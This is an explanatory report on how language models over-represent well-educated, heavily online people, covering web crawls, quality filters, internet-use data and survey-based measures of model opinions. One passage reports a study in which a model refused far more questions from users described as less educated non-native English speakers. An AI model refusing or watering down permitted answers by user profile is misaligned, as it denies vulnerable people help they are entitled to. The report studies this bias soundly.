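# How language models over-represent heavily online, well-educated people, and what this does to rural, low-income and older people

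## What does it mean for a language model to over-represent some people?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them to look up facts, get advice and talk through opinions. About half of adults in the United States used AI chatbots by February 2026, and a quarter used them daily, according to figures in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* by Chen, Weng and Moro (2026).

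A language model over-represents a group when the group has more influence on the model's answers than its share of the population would justify. Researchers suspect that models over-represent well-educated people who spend much of their time online, at the expense of rural people, people on low incomes and older people (usually those aged 65 and over). They suspect this partly because developers build models from enormous amounts of text, mostly taken from the web, and some people write far more of the web than others. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), says models are also influenced by the crowd workers who give feedback on data and models, and by the developers themselves.

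### From web text to chatbot

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the making of a model into stages. Developers first gather text, then remove duplicates and harmful material. They also run quality filters, which are programs that score documents and select which ones enter the pretraining data, the text the model learns from.

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers published the data and code for every step. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), from which the developers drew a training mix of about 6 trillion. Documents can appear in the mix more than once, and those that score well for quality appear more often. Even before training starts, people can therefore be over-represented because they write a lot, or because they write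 in a style that scores highly and the model may train on the same page several times.

In pretraining, the model works through this text and predicts each next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Pretraining the larger version of Olmo 3 took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips. Pretraining doesn't account for which authors are typical of the population, so a fact or opinion that appears often in the data becomes a likely continuation, whoever wrote it.

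A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on example conversations and on judgements about which answers are better. Human feedback training pushes the model towards answers that raters (the people who judge them) prefer, or that another model trained on people's choices scores highly. This stage uses far less data than pretraining. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) lists 4.05 terabytes of pretraining data for the smaller Olmo 3 model and 810 megabytes of preference data, about one five-thousandth as much. A small set of judgements can still change how a model answers, so it matters who makes them.

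Finally, developers build the model into a product, often with web search and content filters, and sometimes with a memory of earlier conversations. What users type becomes part of the model's input, so their spelling, their vocabulary or a remark about their job can alter the answer.

A 74-year-old retired farm worker who lives in a village on a small pension and rarely goes online has probably written almost none of a language model's pretraining data. If she did once post something, a filter that favours polished prose might well have removed it. Probably no one has ever paid her to rate a chatbot's answers either, though she may still use a chatbot.

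### Views, knowledge and service

The complaint that models favour educated, online people covers three separate claims, and writers often run them together.

One way a language model can over-represent some people is by favouring their views. Suppose the last bank in an area plans to close its counter, and a pensioner asks a chatbot whether that is reasonable. The question has no correct answer. If the reply treats online banking as plain progress and mentions the counter as an afterthought, it favours the view of people who already bank online. Researchers test for this by giving a model questions from opinion surveys and comparing the probability it assigns to each answer with the share of real people who chose that answer. A study that Stanford HAI summarised in 2023 found that the models of the time poorly reflected the views of several groups, including people aged 65 and over.

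The claim about knowledge is that models have less accurate information about some people's lives and places. The pensioner asks where she can get a hot lunch near the county hospital, and the chatbot sends her to a café that does not exist. Chen and colleagues sent five models nearly a million requests for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of five US cities, and 31.1 per cent of the restaurants the models named matched no real local business. The rate was higher in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors and fewer online reviews. Newer models did better, with a rate of 24.3 per cent for GPT-6 Luna compared with 35.2 per cent for the older GPT-4o-mini. The study covered only big cities, so extending its findings from thinly reviewed neighbourhoods to villages is an extrapolation.

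*LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models with 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. Many of the narrative questions came from local newspapers and local Reddit forums. The best model got 56.8 per cent of the narrative questions right, and none got more than 15.5 per cent of the numerical ones right. These averages pool urban, suburban and rural counties, so they show that the models' local knowledge was weak in general, but not how much weaker it was for rural places.

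The remaining claim is that models give some people worse answers than others to the same question. For example, a pensioner who mentions that she left school at fifteen might ask whether she can take a painkiller with her blood pressure tablets and get a vague answer or a refusal, while a lecturer who asks the same thing gets a full explanation. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models identical multiple-choice questions, preceded by different descriptions of the user. Claude Opus refused almost 11 per cent of the questions when the user was described as a less educated foreigner who was not a native English speaker, compared with 3.61 per cent when there was no description. Those models are now several generations old. A language model also wrote many of the descriptions, and the researchers concede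 that these leaned towards caricature, which may have exaggerated the effect.

A model can have one of these faults without the others. One that gives the village bus timetable correctly could still favour city taxpayers' views on whether to subsidise the bus. Fixing one fault can also leave a related one in place. Chen and colleagues gave the models a list of 100 real restaurants per neighbourhood and told them to choose ten. Invented restaurants almost disappeared from the answers, but 41.5 per cent of the real ones never came up for any of the 320 user profiles tested.

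### What "representative" can mean

"Representative" has several meanings, so calling for a representative model does not settle how to correct over-representation. In *Missing the Margins*, Sen, Lutz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 211 studies of whether models represent demographic groups. The studies reach opposing conclusions. The reviewers borrow the label "suitcase word" from Chasalow and Levy's *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) for a familiar word into which people pack several different ideas.

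In 1895 the statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a well-chosen sample could stand in for a full count, as an "approximate miniature" of the population. In such a sample, if 3 per cent of a country's people are poor rural pensioners, so are 3 per cent of the people sampled. This is the natural standard for the claim about views, because that claim is about whether opinions appear in the right proportions.

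Coverage, by contrast, requires data to include every relevant group, but not in proportion to its size. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, compare it to Noah's Ark. Sen and colleagues find the same idea in language research, where a sample is representative if it includes the full range of variation in a population. Coverage suits the claim about knowledge, because a model needs some minimum of text about village life to answer questions about it, and 3 per cent of a small collection may fall short of that minimum. Meeting it could require more rural text than a miniature would allow, so the two standards can conflict.

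Sen and colleagues also use the word to mean equal service. On this view, a model that gives health or educational advice should help different groups equally well and have background knowledge about all of them. Data that mirrors the population in miniature or covers every group well doesn't guarantee this, because equal service is judged by the quality of the answers.

No sample can match its population in every respect. Chasalow and Levy point out that nobody can check every trait, and that the sample would also have to match on every combination of traits. A sample may contain the right share of older people and the right share of rural people while its older rural members are all comfortably retired professionals. Combining traits also quickly leaves too little data. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an attempt to rebalance ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which worked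 for only one trait at a time because there were too few pictures to balance pairs such as race and gender.

Survey statisticians can correct a lopsided sample by weighting each answer, as long as they know how likely each person was to be selected. Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work helped establish this. The same correction can't be applied to web text, because nobody drew it as a sample and the chance that a given villager's opinion would end up in it is unknown.

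### Traits that overlap

Old age, low income, limited schooling and rural residence often go together, so people speak of "left-behind" groups as if they were one. In many countries, older people had less schooling than the young, and rural areas have older populations than cities. But some people have only some of these traits, such as a retired judge in a village or a poor student in a capital city. Being heavily online is a different kind of trait, a habit that varies among people of the same age.

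A gap on one trait is therefore weak evidence of a gap on another. Chen and colleagues found that, with other neighbourhood traits held constant, models invented more restaurants where fewer residents had degrees and where population density was lower, but also where household incomes were higher. Anyone who had measured only education and assumed that income would follow the same pattern would have wrongly expected more invented restaurants in poorer neighbourhoods. The researchers suggest that well-off, walkable neighbourhoods may have more small, private places that residents know but that barely appear online.

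Comparisons between countries need similar care. *MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on questions about distances, directions and boundaries. Without outside help, every model did better on places in high-income countries than on places in low-income ones, by 1.0 to 5.8 percentage points. This result concerns the wealth of countries, not of individuals, so it does not apply to a poor pensioner in France or the United States.

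The effects may also add up for people with more than one disadvantage. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that accuracy fell most for users who had little schooling and were not native English speakers. Data are also scarcer where disadvantages combine. Böckling and colleagues sorted places by national income and population density and tried to cover every combination, but their map data yielded only about 20 questions per country for sparsely populated places in low-income countries, compared with about 73 in high-income ones.

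### The causal claim

The usual explanation for this is that some people write more than others, which makes the training data unequal and the model's answers skewed. Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025) write in *Synthetic social data* that text from the internet may over-represent urban people, among others, and under-represent those who are rural, poor or did not grow up with digital technology.

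An example with invented figures shows how much under-representing a group might shift the views a model expresses. Suppose older rural people make up 10 per cent of a country, and 70 per cent of them want to keep a bus subsidy, against 40 per cent of everyone else. National support is then 0.10 × 70 + 0.90 × 40 = 43 per cent. If the group writes only 2 per cent of the text, and the model's answers exactly match the mix of views in that text, support in its answers is 0.02 × 70 + 0.98 × 40 = 40.6 per cent. The shift equals the missing share of text times the difference in opinion, 0.08 × 30 = 2.4 points. Under-representing a small group therefore shifts the overall figure only slightly, and not at all if the group agrees with everyone else.

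The model in this example is 29.4 points away from older rural people, and 27 of those points would remain even if they wrote their full share of the text, because they are a minority. With or without that change, a chatbot that always gave the most likely answer would oppose the subsidy every time. Some of what looks like an effect of skewed data may come from averaging the views of a minority with those of a majority.

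Factual knowledge works differently, and its link to the training data looks more direct, because a model can't learn about a café that no one has written about. *CARTE* (2026), a set of test questions about France, shows that models do better on the capital region than on the other regions, and that agriculture is among the topics they know least about. The regions rank in the same order by score in three separate model families, which *CARTE* attributes to how much the pretraining data covers each region. That is plausible, although questions about Paris might also just be easier.

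Ceron and colleagues offer the most direct check of whether models' opinions match those in their training data. They measured the stance of training documents on eight policy issues, from migration to welfare, and the stance of the models trained on them. The two correlated at 0.88 on average (1 would be a perfect match), and the match was already strong in most of the base models. They stress that this correlation does not prove cause. The stances of the four bodies of pretraining data also correlated with one another at 0.96, so a model would probably have matched another model's data almost as well as its own. The study covers political leaning, which is no substitute for age, income or place of residence.

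A rival account is that models' errors don't consistently favour any group. Ivetta and colleagues describe work by Boelaert and colleagues (2024), who found that models' answers vary too little and that the direction of their errors changes unpredictably from topic to topic. Ivetta's team then compared six models with survey respondents in four countries, and 94.4 per cent of the models' average answers differed significantly from the human average. That result fits either account, because a difference from the average doesn't show whether the models' answers are closer to those of educated or urban people.

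The accounts predict different patterns. If unequal writing is the cause, a model's answers should differ from the population's in the same direction across topics, towards the views of the people who write most. This lean should be present in the base model and change when developers change the training data. Errors whose direction varies by topic would support Boelaert and colleagues' account, and a lean that appears only after human feedback training would suggest that the raters caused it.

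## Whose writing ends up in the training data?

For someone's writing to influence a language model, that person has to get online, write something strangers can read, and write it in a form that developers select for training. Some groups lose a larger share of people than others at each step, and the losses multiply. A group can therefore have nearly equal access to the internet and still supply only a small share of the pretraining data.

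### Who is online

Lack of internet access is now a small obstacle in the United States, where 97 per cent of adults use the internet, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026). Pew, a polling organisation, surveyed 5,511 people in the first half of 2026 and let them answer by post or phone as well as online, so it could reach people who are offline. The table gives the rates for the groups this report covers. The last column shows the share who ever use Reddit, a discussion site that has supplied developers with both text and links. Those figures come from social media questions that Pew put to the same people.

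| Group of US adults | Use the internet | Have home broadband | Ever use Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 99% | 74% | 40% |
| Aged 65 and over | 89% | 71% | 6% |
| Household income under $30,000 | 91% | 57% | 16% |
| Household income $100,000 or more | 99% | 92% | 36% |
| High school or less | 93% | 65% | 12% |
| College graduate | 99% | 89% | 36% |
| Urban | 97% | 75% | 27% |
| Suburban | 97% | 84% | 29% |
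| Rural | 95% | 72% | 16% |

Internet use differs by ten percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults, by eight between the poorest and richest households, and by only two between urban and rural residents. The income gap is much wider for home broadband. In households with less than $30,000 a year, 29 per cent of adults have a smartphone but no broadband at home, compared with 7 per cent in households with $100,000 or more. Writing a long post or editing an encyclopedia article is hard on a phone, so poorer people may write less online as a result, though Pew's figures aren't enough to test this. Rural adults are only slightly behind urban adults on broadband, and both trail suburban adults.

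Training data also contains many years of older pages, written when internet access was far less equal. In 2000, 14 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over used the internet, compared with 70 per cent of those under 30. By 2010 the figures were 43 and 92 per cent. Some people who wrote web pages in middle age have since turned 65, but those pages record their views and lives at the time. Part of the recent rise in older people's internet use may also come from a change in survey method. The rate for people aged 65 and over jumped from 75 to 88 per cent between 2021 and 2023, when Pew switched from phone interviews to web and postal forms.

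Elsewhere in the world, access can still be the main obstacle. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 76 per cent of the world's people use the internet. The rate is 93 per cent in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income ones. It is 82 per cent in urban areas and 63 per cent in rural areas, but that gap comes mostly from poorer countries. According to ITU's *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025), urban people in high-income countries were 1.1 times as likely as rural people to be online. In low-income countries, 14 per cent of rural people were online, little more than a third of the urban rate. ITU's age figures compare people aged 15 to 24 with everyone else, so they don't separate the old from the middle-aged.

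### Who writes on the open web

Developers get most of their web text from crawls, in which a program follows links and copies the pages it reaches. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a large public archive of crawled pages. The web text in training data therefore comes mostly from people who write on pages a crawler can reach.

Groups that differ only slightly in internet use differ widely in Reddit use. College graduates are three times as likely to use Reddit as people with a high school education or less, and adults under 30 are more than six times as likely as those aged 65 and over. Rural adults are almost as likely as urban adults to be online but much less likely to use Reddit. Pew asked whether people ever use the site, not whether they post, so the gaps in posting could be larger or smaller.

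Pew found that 76 per cent of rural adults use Facebook, compared with 67 per cent of urban adults. Among people aged 65 and over, 59 per cent use it. But most Facebook posts are visible only to people who log in, so public crawls such as Common Crawl don't collect them.

Reddit's users have also helped decide which other people's writing ends up in the training data. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, using only links with at least three upvotes. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examines OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of that collection. OpenWebText draws on 311,000 web domains, but 1 per cent of them supply 75 per cent of the documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* are the largest sources, with about 1.5 per cent of the documents each, followed by the *Washington Post*, the *New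 York Times* and Reuters.

These figures count websites rather than writers. A newspaper with hundreds of employees counts as one domain, and so does a blogging platform such as Tumblr, however many people write on it. Still, the voters who picked the links were an unusual group. Gururangan and colleagues cite figures from 2016, when 71 per cent of Reddit's users were men and 59 per cent were between 18 and 29. Men and women now use the site at similar rates, 27 per cent and 23 per cent in Pew's 2026 survey, but collections built from the links of the 2010s still reflect the choices of the earlier, narrower group.

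Wikipedia is another standard source of training data. Anyone may edit it, but a small number of people have written most of it, according to studies by Panciera and colleagues (2009) and by Matei and Britt (2017) that Gururangan and colleagues cite. They also cite Mandiberg (2020), who described a pervasive urban bias in which editors are less likely to come from rural areas and articles about those areas tend to be thinner. Gururangan and colleagues don't say how large either gap is, so this is evidence of the skew's direction but not its size. Thin articles mainly limit what a model knows about rural places, while a shortage of rural editors means fewer rural people help decide what an article on farm subsidies or rural hospitals says.

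Journalists are also a select group. US reporters and news analysts earned a median of $35,950 in 2020, and Gururangan and colleagues suggest that the hardship of starting out in such a trade limits who can afford to enter it. A newspaper article may quote a poor pensioner, but the journalist chooses the quotation and writes the rest of the article.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examines 10.3 million websites from Common Crawl that had a page describing their creator. About three-quarters belonged to organisations. Among individuals' sites, the largest occupational group was arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, with 1.1 million sites. The next four were production (which includes engineers and mechanics as well as makers), community and social service, computing and mathematics, and education. Many of these people have a commercial reason to keep a website,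 such as showing a portfolio or attracting clients, that a retired farm worker does not have.

### How a quality filter works

A raw crawl is full of copied privacy policies, stray computer code, pornography and hate speech, so developers have to choose which documents to keep. Some use simple rules. The developers of Gopher, a 2021 model, removed documents that were too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, or that contained too few common English words such as "the", "of" and "with". Many others have used a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort documents into two classes.

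To build one, developers choose a set of reference texts that they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles and books, and a random set of web pages. The program counts how often each word or short run of words appears in every document. In the simplest version, called logistic regression, it gives each word a weight and computes a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

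Here x₁, x₂ and so on measure how often each word appears in the document, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and b is a constant. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until reference texts score close to 1 and random pages close to 0. Words that are more common in the reference texts get positive weights, and words that are more common on random pages get negative ones. The developers then score every page in the crawl and either keep those above a cut-off or pick pages at random, with higher-scoring pages more likely to be picked.

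The classifier measures how closely a page resembles the reference texts. It doesn't measure whether the page is true or useful, and it uses no information about the author. If a few kinds of people wrote most of the reference texts, pages by similar people will tend to score higher, even though no one intended it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) warns that a reference collection may lean towards or away from particular demographic groups and dialects.

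### The GPT-3 filter and the school newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues tested this with the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The filter is several generations behind current practice, but the study is still unusually direct evidence on income, education and rural residence.

The researchers rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description. For reference texts, they used 80 million words each from Wikipedia, OpenWebText and a collection of e-books called Books3. They compared these with 240 million words from a September 2019 web crawl. The classifier told the two kinds of text apart with about 92 per cent accuracy on unseen examples.

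They then needed text with known origins, which is rare on the web. They used American high school newspapers because a school's address can be matched to census data on the surrounding area. They gathered articles from schools that used the same website template, and kept those published between 2010 and 2019 by high schools with at least 100 articles. That left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools in 552 counties, covering every state.

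Subject and style made a large difference to the scores. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, compared with pieces about food, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower, and doubling a piece's length raised its score by about 9 points.

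For the social comparison, the researchers averaged the scores for each school and ran a regression on 968 schools. A regression estimates how the score changes with one trait while the others stay fixed. These traits had statistically significant effects:

| Trait of the school or its area | Coefficient | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the county's population that is rural | −0.069 | 6.9 points lower in a wholly rural county than in a wholly urban one |
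| Share of adults with a degree | 0.059 | 1 point higher for every 17 percentage points more graduates |
| Median home value | 0.010 | 1 point higher for each doubling |
| Number of students | 0.006 | 0.6 points higher for each doubling |
| Public rather than private school | 0.015 | 1.5 points higher |

Each effect is modest, but the traits often go together. One school might be in a wholly rural county where 15 per cent of adults have degrees. Another might have four times as many students and be in a wholly urban county where 55 per cent of adults have degrees and homes cost four times as much. The coefficients predict a gap of 6.9 + 2.4 + 2.0 + 1.2 = 12.5 points between them, more than half of it from rural residence alone. The regression already accounts for home values and degrees, so differences in wealth and education don't fully explain the rural effect.

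The regression's R-squared was 0.14, so all these traits together explained 14 per cent of the variation in scores between schools. The rest came from other things, such as what students chose to write about or how a teacher ran the paper. Many rural papers must therefore have scored above urban ones, and the filter would be little use for guessing where an article came from. But when a filter is applied to billions of pages, a small average difference in scores is enough to shift the overall mix.

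The regression doesn't show how the effect arises. It includes no measure of topic, and the opinion pieces suggest that topic matters a great deal. Rural students may have scored lower because they wrote about the school dance in the first person while students elsewhere wrote about the election, rather than because of anything rural in their language. Their writing is equally likely to be left out of the training data in either case, but the remedy would depend on the cause.

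Teenagers wrote the articles in the sample, so the study provides no evidence about older people. The researchers knew the average wealth and education of each student's area, but not those of the individual student. They also think their sample missed the poorest schools, which may have no website, and the richest, which may have their own publishing platform. GPT-3's developers drew pages at random according to their scores, so a lower score reduced a page's chance of inclusion, but the regression doesn't show by how much.

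Gururangan and colleagues checked the filter against three other standards of quality, and the results suggest that its scores mostly reflect subject and genre, though they may reflect a little of what a teacher would call good writing. This makes it less likely that schools with more money score higher simply because they publish better writing. Scores did not differ significantly between 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable. For 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' marks was only 0.12. The scores depended far more on the exam question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they really are, for example, scored much higher than essays on whether to travel in a group. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry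 and plays scored below non-fiction, and also below the amateur fan fiction used for comparison.

### Filters since GPT-3

Lucy and colleagues did a broader audit two years later. They rebuilt ten filters that developers of GPT-3, LLaMA, Gopher and other models had used to select for quality or detect English. They then scored one page from each of 10.3 million websites and compared the scores with how the websites' creators described themselves.

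Their results again suggest that subject matter affects which pages are filtered out. When they used a filter like GPT-3's to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, it removed 33 per cent of the pages by self-described home inspectors and 24 per cent of those by estate agents. When they kept only the top-scoring tenth, 38 per cent of the pages by news correspondents and 37 per cent of those by game developers remained. Home inspectors and estate agents are not especially poor, but their pages probably read like advertisements, whereas correspondents write the kind of text used as the filter's reference.

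Five of the quality filters also gave lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations, a relationship the researchers describe as small but significant. They found no significant link between a country's economic output and the scores of its pages. Organisations did worse than individuals, although the researchers had expected them to do better because they have editors and budgets. Gopher's rules, for example, removed 28.3 per cent of organisations' pages and 25.9 per cent of individuals'. The audit did not cover age, or compare rural with urban areas within a country.

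By 2024 some developers had stopped using quality classifiers. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* lists three well-known data sets built without one and describes the value of such filtering as an open question. Other developers kept the classifier but changed the selection criteria. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used data set from 2024, contains web pages selected for educational value. Its developers had a large language model rate a sample of pages on how much a student could learn from them, then trained a small classifier to reproduce those ratings across the whole crawl.

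Educational filters probably still favor text that reads like a lesson, even though they no longer compare pages with Wikipedia directly. The effect on rural people is hard to guess. An agricultural college's guide to lambing would probably score well, and a model trained on it would learn something about farm life, but a shepherd's complaint about the price of feed would probably score badly. Such a filter could therefore keep a good deal of text about rural life while removing much of what rural people write themselves. This would do more to preserve a model's knowledge of rural life than to keep its views balanced.

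The closest thing to an audit of this kind of filter concerns dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open training data sets for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. A program labelled 0.18 per cent of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, as African American Language. The share was 0.03 per cent in FineWeb and 0.0009 per cent, about a thirtieth of that, in FineWeb-Edu, which was selected from FineWeb.

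That drop probably exaggerates what happened to genuine writing in the dialect. When native speakers checked texts from another data set that the program had labelled as the dialect, they found features of it in fewer than half. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which an educational filter would remove whoever wrote them. But Deas and colleagues also tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters directly, and 13 of them gave lower scores to texts labelled as African American Language than to texts labelled as mainstream white English. This shows that filters can respond to how people write as well as to what they write about, although dialect is not a measure of income, age or residence.

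Deas and colleagues add two findings that matter for any group. Most of the filters scored transcripts of ordinary conversation higher than song lyrics or social media posts, but such transcripts are rare online. They conclude that the choice of sources may affect the dialect's share more than the filters do. They also found that text resembling a group's language often comes from someone else. Annotators judged that 51 per cent of the texts in which they recognised the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not appear to be written by a human, and some of the rest came from company accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. Counting documents that sound rural or elderly would have the same problem.

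Other recent audits look at whom a text mentions rather than who wrote it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examines four filters that developers use to remove toxic or sexual text. Of the sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual words caught 76.8 per cent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those mentioning people who are not transgender. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5 per cent of the flagged text they reviewed. On age, Lucy and colleagues point to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of a filter for captioned pictures. That filter excluded data from older women and younger men at higher rates, but the results may not carry over to filters for text.

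Stranisci and colleagues slightly overstate the gap when they write that no one had systematically assessed the broader representational effects of the filters in modern language models, given Lucy and colleagues' work two years earlier. But none of these audits tests whether an educational filter favors text by writers of a particular age, income or home area. For those traits, the evidence on quality filters comes from older designs, and the evidence on rural residence within a country comes from teenagers' newspaper articles. Outsiders also can't run such a test on most commercial models, because developers seldom describe their filters in enough detail to rebuild them.

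### How a group's share shrinks

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group makes up 20 per cent of the population and its members post half as much text as everyone else. If other people write 1 unit each, then for every 100 people the group writes 20 × 0.5 = 10 units and the others write 80. The group therefore writes 10 / 90, or about 11 per cent, of the raw text.

Now suppose a quality filter keeps 7 per cent of the group's text and 10 per cent of everyone else's. That leaves 0.7 units from the group and 8 from everyone else, so the group's share falls to 0.7 / 8.7, or about 8 per cent. A fifth of the population then supplies about a twelfth of the training text, although no single step excluded the group.

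The calculation is shorter with odds, the ratio of the group's text to everyone else's. The group starts at 20 to 80, or 0.25. Posting half as much multiplies this by 0.5, and the filter multiplies it by 7/10, which gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.0875, or a share of 8 per cent, as before. Each further step multiplies the odds by another factor. If the group's members were also only nine-tenths as likely to be online, roughly the current American ratio between people aged 65 and over and those under 30, the share would drop to about 7 per cent. If the developers then repeated high-scoring pages, as Olmo 3's did, so that the average page by other people appeared 1.5 times and the average page by the group 1.2 times, the share would drop to about 6 per cent.

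In the bus subsidy example, older rural people made up 10 per cent of a country but wrote 2 per cent of the text. By the same arithmetic, their share after this filter would be 2 per cent if they posted about a quarter as much as everyone else.

Whether 0.7 is a realistic factor for the filter depends on the group and the filter. In Lucy and colleagues' test, a filter that kept 90 per cent of all pages kept about 67 per cent of home inspectors' pages, a factor of about 0.74, and home inspectors were among the hardest-hit occupations. The small effect of occupational prestige implies a factor much closer to 1 for most jobs. The drop in African American Language between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu would imply a factor of about 0.03 if the labels were accurate, so a strict modern filter could have a much larger effect than the example assumes.

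In this example, the posting gap reduces the group's share of the data more than the filter does. The group would have 11 per cent of the data if the filter treated everyone's text alike, and about 15 per cent if its members posted as much as everyone else but the filter remained lopsided.

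## How is a model's closeness to a group measured, and what did the first large study find?

Lopsided training data doesn't prove that a model expresses lopsided views. To check, researchers need to compare the model's answers with those of different groups of people, in the same form. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) does this using OpinionQA, a collection of survey questions and people's answers to them. A Stanford HAI brief of the same name is based on the study.

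### The questions and the people

OpinionQA contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021. The questions cover guns, privacy, driverless cars, family life, health, race and many other subjects. Between 2,524 and 10,221 people answered each survey. Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, and it gives people without internet access a tablet or takes their answers by phone. The survey answers therefore include those of people who write little or nothing online.

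The researchers sorted respondents into 60 groups by traits such as age, income, education, religion and political ideology. For each question, they calculated each group's opinion distribution, which is the share of the group that chose each answer. They used Pew's weights, which count some respondents more heavily to make up for people the survey missed. Each group is defined by only one trait, such as being 65 or over or having a family income below $30,000, so the study has no scores for people who are both old and poor.

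### How a model answers a survey

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company. They classed four as base models: OpenAI's ada and davinci, and AI21's j1-grande and j1-jumbo. Davinci is the base version of GPT-3.

The other five had further training with human input: AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta and OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Text-davinci-001 learned from example answers that people had written, rather than from raters' choices between answers, but Santurkar and colleagues count both methods as human feedback. They relied on the companies' public descriptions and warn that j1-grande may have had some extra training too.

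The researchers showed a model one question at a time, with its options labelled A, B, C and so on, followed by the word "Answer:". They could then read the probability the model gave each letter as the next token, without asking the same question hundreds of times.

The companies' systems returned these probabilities as logarithms, which the researchers converted back. One of their examples is a question about how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The log probabilities are −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount", and −13.4 and −14.8 for the other two answers. Raising e to these powers gives 0.549, 0.449 and two numbers close to zero. Dividing each by their total, 0.998, gives an opinion distribution of 55 per cent "a great deal" and 45 per cent "a fair amount".

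Dividing by the total hides how much probability the model gave to text that was not an answer. The answer letters together received 30 per cent or more of the probability on average, which Santurkar and colleagues consider reasonable, but a model near 30 per cent would have put most of its probability on other text. They also left refusals out of the distribution and compared them separately. Pew's respondents declined to answer 1.5 per cent of the time, while text-davinci-003 gave the refusal option an average probability of 2.0 per cent and davinci gave it 13.7 per cent.

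### The representativeness score

To compare a model with a group, the researchers calculated a representativeness score between 0 and 1:

score = average over all questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

N is the number of possible answers, not counting refusal. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other. Each move counts as the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. The greatest possible distance is N − 1, when the group's answers are all at one end of the scale and the model's are all at the other. Dividing by N − 1 makes questions with different numbers of answers comparable.

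Suppose a model and a group answer a question with four ordered options as follows:

| Answer | Model | Group | Model's running total | Group's running total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% | 30 |
| A fair amount | 20% | 30% | 30% | 70% | 40 |
| Not too much | 30% | 20% | 60% | 90% | 30 |
| Not at all | 40% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

One way to make the model match the group with the least total movement is to move 30 per cent of its answers three steps, from "not at all" to "a great deal", and 10 per cent one step, from "not too much" to "a fair amount". The distance is therefore 0.30 × 3 + 0.10 × 1 = 1.0. Adding up the differences between the model's and the group's running totals gives the same result, 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 1.0. With four answer options the greatest possible distance is 3, so the score for this question is 1 − 1.0/3 = 0.67.

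Santurkar and colleagues chose this measure because survey answers usually have an order. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that always answers "not at all". The Wasserstein distance is 1 for "a fair amount" and 3 for "not at all", which gives scores of 0.67 and 0. A measure based only on how much the distributions overlap would give both models the same score. The researchers placed answers such as "neither good nor bad" in the middle of the scale.

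To score well, a model has to match the spread of opinion in a group as well as its most common view, so the score should not be read as a rate of agreement. Suppose another model put all its probability on "a great deal", the most popular answer in the group above. Matching the group would mean moving 30 per cent of its answers one step, 20 per cent two steps and 10 per cent three steps, which again gives a distance of 1.0. This model would score 0.67, the same as the model in the table, whose preferences are the reverse of the group's.

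A low score also doesn't prove that a group is missing from the training data, because no model can score 1 with two groups that disagree. In the bus subsidy example, a model that matched the country's 43 per cent support would score 0.97 with everyone else but only 0.73 with older rural people, 70 per cent of whom were in favour.

### Which groups the models matched

None of the nine models matched the American public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any of the models was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ from each other on climate change.

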